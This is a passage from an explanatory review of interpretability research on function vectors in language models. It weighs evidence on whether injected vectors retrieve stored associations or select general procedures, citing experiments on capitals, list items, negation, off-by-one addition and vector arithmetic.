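| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words are clearly not enough for antonyms, capitalising or translation. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains information beyond the words it favours.

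The results for the full vocabulary are harder to interpret. The output layer turns the 4,096 numbers of GPT-J's hidden state into about 50,000 scores. Matching all of those scores exactly would almost completely determine the vector's direction, but not its length. So a perfectly matched copy, scaled to the right length, should work about as well as the original. The shortfall probably comes from small errors in the match, or a difference in length, rather than from information that the vocabulary can't express.

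Using only the top 100 tokens creates the opposite problem. About 100 constraints leave some 4,000 of the vector's dimensions free, and whatever the optimisation puts in them could disrupt the model. This may be why the results for capitals are reversed, with the copy that matched fewer tokens doing better. Both figures also varied a lot between runs, by 18.5 and 15.1 points.

In a more convincing experiment, Todd and colleagues measured how much injection changed words' log probabilities. With the capitals vector and the query "South Africa", the log probability of the start of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7, which is about a 110-fold rise in probability if the logarithms are natural. "London" rose by only 1.3, or less than fourfold, even though it is one of the words the vector itself favours. With "Syria" as the query, the largest rise was for "Damascus". A vector that only boosted a fixed list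 of words could not do this, because it would add the same amount to each word's score for every query.

For South Africa, the next largest rises were for the beginnings of the names Johannesburg and, apparently, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. For Syria, they included Raqqa and Aleppo. Looking up a country in a table of capitals would raise only the capital, so the vector's effect seems closer to "name a city in this country", with some preference for the capital. The model could still have learned all of these associations in pretraining.

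### Steering early, reading the answer late

Nadaf compared the layers where vectors work best with the layers where the logit lens can find the right answer, and found a large gap for some tasks. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, the best layer for the capitals vector averaged 5.2, while the answer first became readable at layer 30. For past tenses in the same model, the figures were 13.8 and 24. In Nadaf's summary, steering works at layers 2–8 and answers are readable at layers 28–32. Nadaf concludes that vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

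The order makes sense, since an instruction has to come before its result. But the layers were less consistent than the summary suggests. The best layer for antonyms on base Llama averaged 11, while a later passage lists the most effective layers as 12–18 for base Llama and 24–32 for its tuned version.

Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that vectors can work when the answer isn't readable at any layer. On the capitals task, base Llama reached 88% accuracy with the vector injected at layer 4. Without the vector, the right city was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Ten of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern, with vector accuracy above 10% and lens accuracy below 10%.

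These figures measure different things. The lens readings come from prompts without demonstrations or a vector. The model usually answers these prompts badly, and the lens is unlikely to show an answer that the model isn't about to give. The scoring also differs. A lens reading counts only if it shows the answer's first token, while a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in about five tokens of output.

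Nadaf repeated the reading after injecting the vector, but the best result for capitals on base Llama was still only 7.8%. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. If the answer rarely shows up even there, it probably comes a few tokens later or starts with a different token from the one being checked, perhaps because of a space or spelling difference. The low score therefore isn't good evidence of a hidden route from the vector to the answer. In the tuned Mistral model, injecting a vector for the colours of objects raised lens accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%, so in that case the later layers evidently turned the vector into a readable answer.

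Nadaf tried two more powerful ways of reading the hidden states. The first, a tuned lens, learns to rescale and shift the numbers at each layer before decoding them, in case the early layers represent words differently. It raised only one of 14 unreadable cases above the threshold, from 4.7% to 12.8%. (The count of 14 doesn't match the ten in the main comparison.) The second was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state. Nadaf used a control network with shuffled answers to measure how well a network could do without using the input properly.

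The probe recovered answers in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the tuned Gemma model, it put the right letter in its top ten guesses 91.2% of the time at layer 38 of 42, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. For object colours, the probe scored at least 82% in every model, but the controls did just as well because ten guesses cover most of the common colours.

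Both checks also used prompts without an injected vector. They show that a plain query sometimes already carries information about the answer in a form that the output layer can't read. This is compatible with lookup, since a vector might help the later layers use an existing association. Nadaf's broader finding that vectors work best on tasks the model can do gives reason to expect this. But neither check shows what the later layers do to a hidden state after a vector is injected.

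### Other kinds of computation have the same profile

The vector's weaker effect at late layers is consistent with both looking up a stored mapping and describing a new rule, because later layers would have to apply either one. In the small transformers of Gibson and colleagues, for example, the second MLP used the pooled vector whether that vector identified a memorised chain or described a new one. A vector inserted after that MLP would come too late in either case.

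Todd and colleagues' own results on extraction tasks suggest the same thing. In these tasks, such as picking the last item of a list or the one fruit among several animals, the answer is already in the query. The model doesn't need to retrieve it from its weights, so a memory for input-output pairs should matter less. Yet in Llama 2 70B, accuracy often dropped sharply at around layer 48, the same depth as for recall tasks. In GPT-J, the extraction curves were flatter, which fits better with the idea that recall depends on particular later layers. Because the models differ, it is hard to draw a general conclusion.

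Vectors for less familiar kinds of task also work best at certain layers. *AlgoTrace* (2025) extracts vectors for steps in a reasoning process, such as generating a new path through a graph. These worked best at about layer 17, slightly before the middle of the model. The path vector increased the number of paths that the model generated by 58%. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), vectors for relations between objects in images worked best around layer 19. The paper attributes this to nonlinear computation spread over the model's depth, as Todd and colleagues do for word tasks. A model can't have stored the layout of a new image or the paths in a new graph, although it may well have learned the general operation in pretraining.

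A better way to separate retrieval from other computation is to disable particular later components after injecting the vector. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for two patterns of arbitrary tokens in Gemma 2 2B. In one, the third item repeats the first (ABA), and in the other it repeats the second (ABB). The researchers added a function vector at layer 12 to prompts without demonstrations, then disabled one of two groups of attention heads at the query position:

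| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector | 86% | 89% |
| Vector, with nine readout heads disabled | 13% | 29% |
| Vector, with seven symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |

Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the effect was specific to the function vector. The model evidently needs the readout heads to turn the vector into an answer. Since the answer is a token from the prompt, these heads presumably copy it from there. Here the vector seems to direct attention rather than complete a key for a stored pair. This is compatible with the weak form of the lookup account, but it is evidence against explaining every vector by MLP memories.

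The missing comparison would combine this design with Merullo and colleagues'. Researchers could inject vectors for recall tasks and for copying tasks, then replace the outputs of the later MLPs with their averages. If the model could still copy but could no longer recall, the vectors would depend on MLPs mainly when the model has to supply the answer itself. Making the same replacement on ordinary prompts with demonstrations would show how much of the damage was specific to injection, since removing MLPs can disrupt a model in many ways.

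Even a clean result would not show whether the MLPs store pairs such as walk–walked or a general procedure for forming the past tense, because removing the MLPs would disable either one.

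## Does the vector select a table of associations or a general procedure?

The choice of task can sometimes show whether a model uses a table or a general procedure, although removing its later MLPs can't separate a stored list of past tenses from a stored rule for forming them. A table works only for the inputs it contains. Todd and colleagues used 197 countries and their capitals, and there are only 26 letters to change to upper case, so a model could easily store every pair. But a table couldn't cover the task of picking the last item of an arbitrary five-word list, because even a 1,000-word vocabulary gives 10¹⁵ possible lists, while GPT-J has about 6 × 10⁹ weights. A model that handles such lists must have a procedure that works whatever words they contain.

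### Picking an item from a list

Hendel and colleagues asked seven models for the first or last letter of a list. The first letter is a weak test, because the models often gave it with neither demonstrations nor a task vector, from 30% of the time in GPT-J to 96% in LLaMA 30B. They seldom gave the last letter without help:

| Model | Neither | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
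| LLaMA 13B | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaMA 30B | 2% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-J 6B | 24% | 64% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6% | 98% | 100% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8% | 60% | 98% |
| Pythia 12B | 9% | 98% | 100% |

On average, the vector kept about 81% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations. The figure was about 90% for both capital cities and changing letters to upper case, so vectors did only slightly worse on the list task.

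A model could conceivably store a table of these lists. If every list has three letters, like Hendel and colleagues' example "a,b,c", there are only 26³ = 17,576 of them. But pretraining would have done little to make a model store them all. The procedure could also be very simple, since the last letter comes just before the arrow and the model only has to copy it.

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on lists of three or five words, which have far too many possible combinations to store in a table. They report that the vectors made GPT-J pick the right item from a list much more often. Some of their other tasks ask for the one person, place or organisation named in a sentence. For these, a model probably needs both associations to recognise the name and a procedure to find it in a new sentence.

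Their English-to-French vector is another reason to doubt the table view. They extracted it from pairs of single words, yet GPT-J sometimes gave the French word and then kept writing in French. Neither a table of word pairs nor the demonstrations contained any French grammar, so the grammar must have come from the weights. Their "next item" vector is harder to classify, because the model could do most of the task with a few memorised sequences. With this vector, GPT-J went from Sunday to Monday, December to January, "z" to "a" and 21 to 22.

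The list results are evidence against the strong form of the lookup account, at least as an explanation of every vector. The model may still look up capital cities in a table. The results are consistent with the weak form, because the vector could be selecting a procedure that the model learned in pretraining. Copying whatever item is at a given position is a general procedure, even if the table is said to store the position rather than a list.

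Made-up words would also test whether the vector for capitalising selects a table of associations or a general procedure. Todd and colleagues took their words for that task from a list that ChatGPT wrote, so their success doesn't show whether the vector works on a string like "blorvit".

### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If vectors select procedures, it may be possible to select two at once. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy gives Italy, First-Capital gives Rome and Last-Copy gives France. They extracted a function vector for each of these tasks and combined the three to make a vector for Last-Capital, which should give Paris:

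$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

This works exactly if each vector is the sum of a part $p$ for the position and a part $o$ for the operation on the item found there:

$$(p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{copy}}) + (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{capital}}) - (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{copy}}) = p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{capital}}$$

Anything that all three vectors share, such as a tendency towards one-word answers, appears once in the result because the formula adds it twice and subtracts it once. Any component specific to one vector's combination of position and operation stays in the result as an error.

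Todd and colleagues compared the sum with a function vector extracted in the usual way from demonstrations of the combined task (the "own vector" in the table). The scores cover all queries, including those the model got wrong when given demonstrations.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, own vector | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, own vector | Llama 2 70B, sum |
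|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
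| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In GPT-J, the sum scored 0.60 on capitals, almost twice the score with ten examples, but only 0.06 on French. This pattern didn't hold in Llama 2 13B, where the sum scored only 0.37 on capitals, compared with 0.73 for the task's own vector and 0.86 with examples.

The results for the 70B model are the most informative. On every task, the sum scored between zero and eight points higher than the task's own vector, as one would expect if the vectors split into a position and an operation. The sum did poorly on French, but so did the task's own vector, so the arithmetic didn't cause the failure. Neither vector could make the model translate the last word of a list, although the model did so 84% of the time from examples.

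The summed vector beat ten examples, so accuracy with demonstrations isn't an upper limit on what a vector can get out of a model. GPT-J must already have been able to find the last country and name its capital in at least 60% of cases, and the examples brought out only about half of that ability. Perhaps the simpler tasks gave cleaner vectors than the combined task did.

A useful control would inject an ordinary country-to-capital vector, with no position part, on the same lists. If GPT-J tended to name the capital of the nearest country, it would score well on Last-Capital even though the vector carried no information about position. In the letter tasks of Hendel and colleagues, the LLaMA models were strongly biased toward the first item without a vector, so they would have needed the position part. GPT-J had only a slight bias.

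### One new function or two selections?

Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms. If so, the summed vector selects one mechanism of each kind, and the model's existing connections pass the chosen word to the transformation. With five positions and eight operations, 13 stored procedures would cover 40 tasks, and selecting one of those tasks would take only log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits.

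A combined task could then be new in the sense that the model might never have seen a list of countries paired with the capital of the last one, and might have no single stored mapping for it. But the procedures for finding the last item and naming its capital would still come from the weights, because the vector wouldn't describe them.

The lookup account's prediction for combined tasks depends on what the weights store. If they store one complete mapping per task, a sum of task vectors should fail whenever the combined task has no mapping. If they store parts that work together, a sum can succeed on a combined task the model never learned as a whole. The experiment can't distinguish these versions because the models got every combined task right at least a quarter of the time when given examples. A much better test would use a combined task that a model almost never gets right from examples,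 even though it can do both parts.

### Vectors for negation

Another way to look for a general procedure is to apply a single vector to new combinations of words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, did this for sentences containing "not", "no" or "n't". Their abstract says that function vectors can be "composed" for finding the negation word, but "composed" here means constructed, and they did not add vectors together. Someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". They were interested in this ability, called systematicity, which a table of sentences would not provide.

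They tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on two kinds of task: giving the negation word in a sentence and identifying the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. For "I do not call customer service often", the model had to write out the scope ("not call customer service often") in one version of the scope task, put brackets round it in another, and give only its last word ("often") in a third. The 1,078 test sentences used different word combinations from the demonstrations.

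With ten demonstrations, the models found the negation word 62% and 64% of the time. Injected vectors restored about 90% of those correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. For scope, they restored between 0% and 50%. Qwen had written out the scope correctly 76% of the time from demonstrations, so an inability to do the task doesn't fully explain its poor results with vectors.

The success on negation words is weaker evidence of a procedure than it looks. A simple heuristic scored 65% on this task, slightly better than either model did with demonstrations. The task also has only three possible answers. If the models mostly answered "not", the test would mainly retain sentences where "not" was right, and a vector that favoured that word would score well without finding anything in the sentence.

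Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may fail on scope because extracting several tokens is hard to convey in a vector, or because the models don't understand what scope is. GPT-J's vectors also had little effect when the task asked only for the last word of the scope, so the length of the answer is a less likely cause. But the model still has to work out where the scope ends, and Tikhonov and colleagues found that single vectors often fail on tasks with several steps. The negation results therefore show that the vectors generalise to new sentences on a task that may need very little understanding of them, but have limited success on the harder scope task.

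### Adding one to every sum

These experiments apply familiar operations to familiar inputs. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a familiar operation, adding one, in an unfamiliar place, the answer to a sum. A typical prompt was "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the correct continuation is 7. To rule out copying, they tested six models on sums whose answers did not appear in the examples. All six learned to add one to some extent and improved with more examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect.

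To find out how Gemma 2 9B did this, they ran it on ordinary and altered versions of the same sums. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the ordinary run into the altered run, and checked whether the answer moved from 7 back towards 6. From the heads that mattered, they propose the following mechanism:

1. At "1+1=", the earlier layers compute 2.
2. At the "3" that follows, one group of heads attends back to the "=" and records the mismatch between the expected and the actual answer.
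3. At the final "=", six heads attend to the answers in the examples and add a signal for "+1" to the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
4. In the last two layers, further heads help combine this signal with the sum, which gives 7.

The evidence that the six heads matter is strong. With 16 examples, the model gave the altered answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from the ordinary run, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

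They also added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Together with the outputs of three weaker heads, these shifted the answer to 4. Each head contributed differently. For example, one raised the score of the next digit, while another lowered the score of the original digit. The signal can therefore act on a number that didn't come from addition.

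Adding one is familiar, so the weak form of the lookup account can explain this result as two known procedures, addition and "next number", applied in sequence. But the model had to get the size of the shift from the examples, since it can't have found the change by recognising a common task. When Ye and colleagues changed the shift to two or to a negative number, the heads' outputs changed too, and one head contributed mainly to shifts of two. The signal seems to set a quantity, much as the vectors that shifted months did.

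It is unclear how general this quantity is. Gemma and Llama 3 mostly did worse with larger shifts, as they might if they knew only a few small shifts well. Gemma was an exception for shifts of plus and minus ten, perhaps because it processes numbers one digit at a time.

Ye and colleagues found that the same six heads were also important in four other tasks: off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions where every answer shifted one letter forward, a Caesar cipher that turned "c" into "e", and addition in base 8. In all four, replacing the heads' outputs sharply reduced accuracy on the altered task and made the model more likely to give the ordinary answer. The model still got some of the multiple-choice and cipher answers right, so other heads must also contribute to those tasks.

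Base-8 addition shows a limit of this mechanism. The sum 60+16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, so the model can keep the ordinary answer. But 25+16 is 43 in base 8 instead of 41, and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. With 32 examples in the prompt, Gemma correctly kept the ordinary answer in 93 of 100 sums like 60+16, but it changed the right digits in only 14 of 100 sums like 25+16 and 16 of 100 like 13+35. It could pick up a shift from the examples but mostly failed to work out when to apply it.

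These heads differ from the ones that make up ordinary function vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the method of Todd and colleagues finds its ten strongest heads in layers 9 to 16, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads contribute when a task has a second step. A standard function vector would leave out their signal, so if it failed on off-by-one addition, the model might still have a portable representation of the change.

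Ye and colleagues claim only to have found one case of function induction, limited to tasks whose second step is some kind of shift. The heads they identified account for about 78% of the effect in Gemma.

### Is the vector a label or an instruction?

A vector could specify a task even if it relies entirely on procedures in the weights and contains nothing about how to do the task. Much ordinary software works this way. For example, a short program that sorts a list and prints the last item specifies a task, but it calls a routine that someone else wrote to do the sorting. On this view, a vector that works on new inputs and combines with other vectors deserves to be called a task representation rather than a mere label. Todd and colleagues make a similar comparison with function references.

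If "label" means an arbitrary catalogue number, the two descriptions lead to different predictions, because adding and subtracting such labels should produce nothing useful. The vector sums in Llama 2 70B are evidence against this meaning of "label". So are the small transformers' vectors for new linear functions, because no finite list of labels could cover all such functions.

Task vectors could be labels and still have structure. Many libraries use shelf marks with one part for the subject and another for the author, so a reader can work out a book's mark without having seen the book. But the mark is useful only if the library owns the book. If task vectors are labels of this kind, a sum of vectors will work only when the model already stores the combined task as a single mapping. If a sum also works for combinations that have no stored mapping of their own, the vector is doing more than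 selecting a mapping.

If the defender also accepts that stored parts can combine freely, both sides would expect a vector to work on new combinations of procedures the model has, and to fail when a necessary procedure is missing. They would disagree only about whether to call such a vector a label.

Selecting procedures still doesn't specify a full program, because a program also fixes their order. Starting from 3, doubling and then adding one gives 7, while adding one and then doubling gives 8. The sum of the vectors for "double" and "add one" is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish the two programs. The list tasks avoid this problem because the model has to find the last country before it can name the capital. Researchers could instead extract a separate vector from demonstrations of each program. If each vector reliably made the model apply the steps in the demonstrated order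 to new numbers, it would have to carry some information about how the steps fit together, as well as which steps to use.
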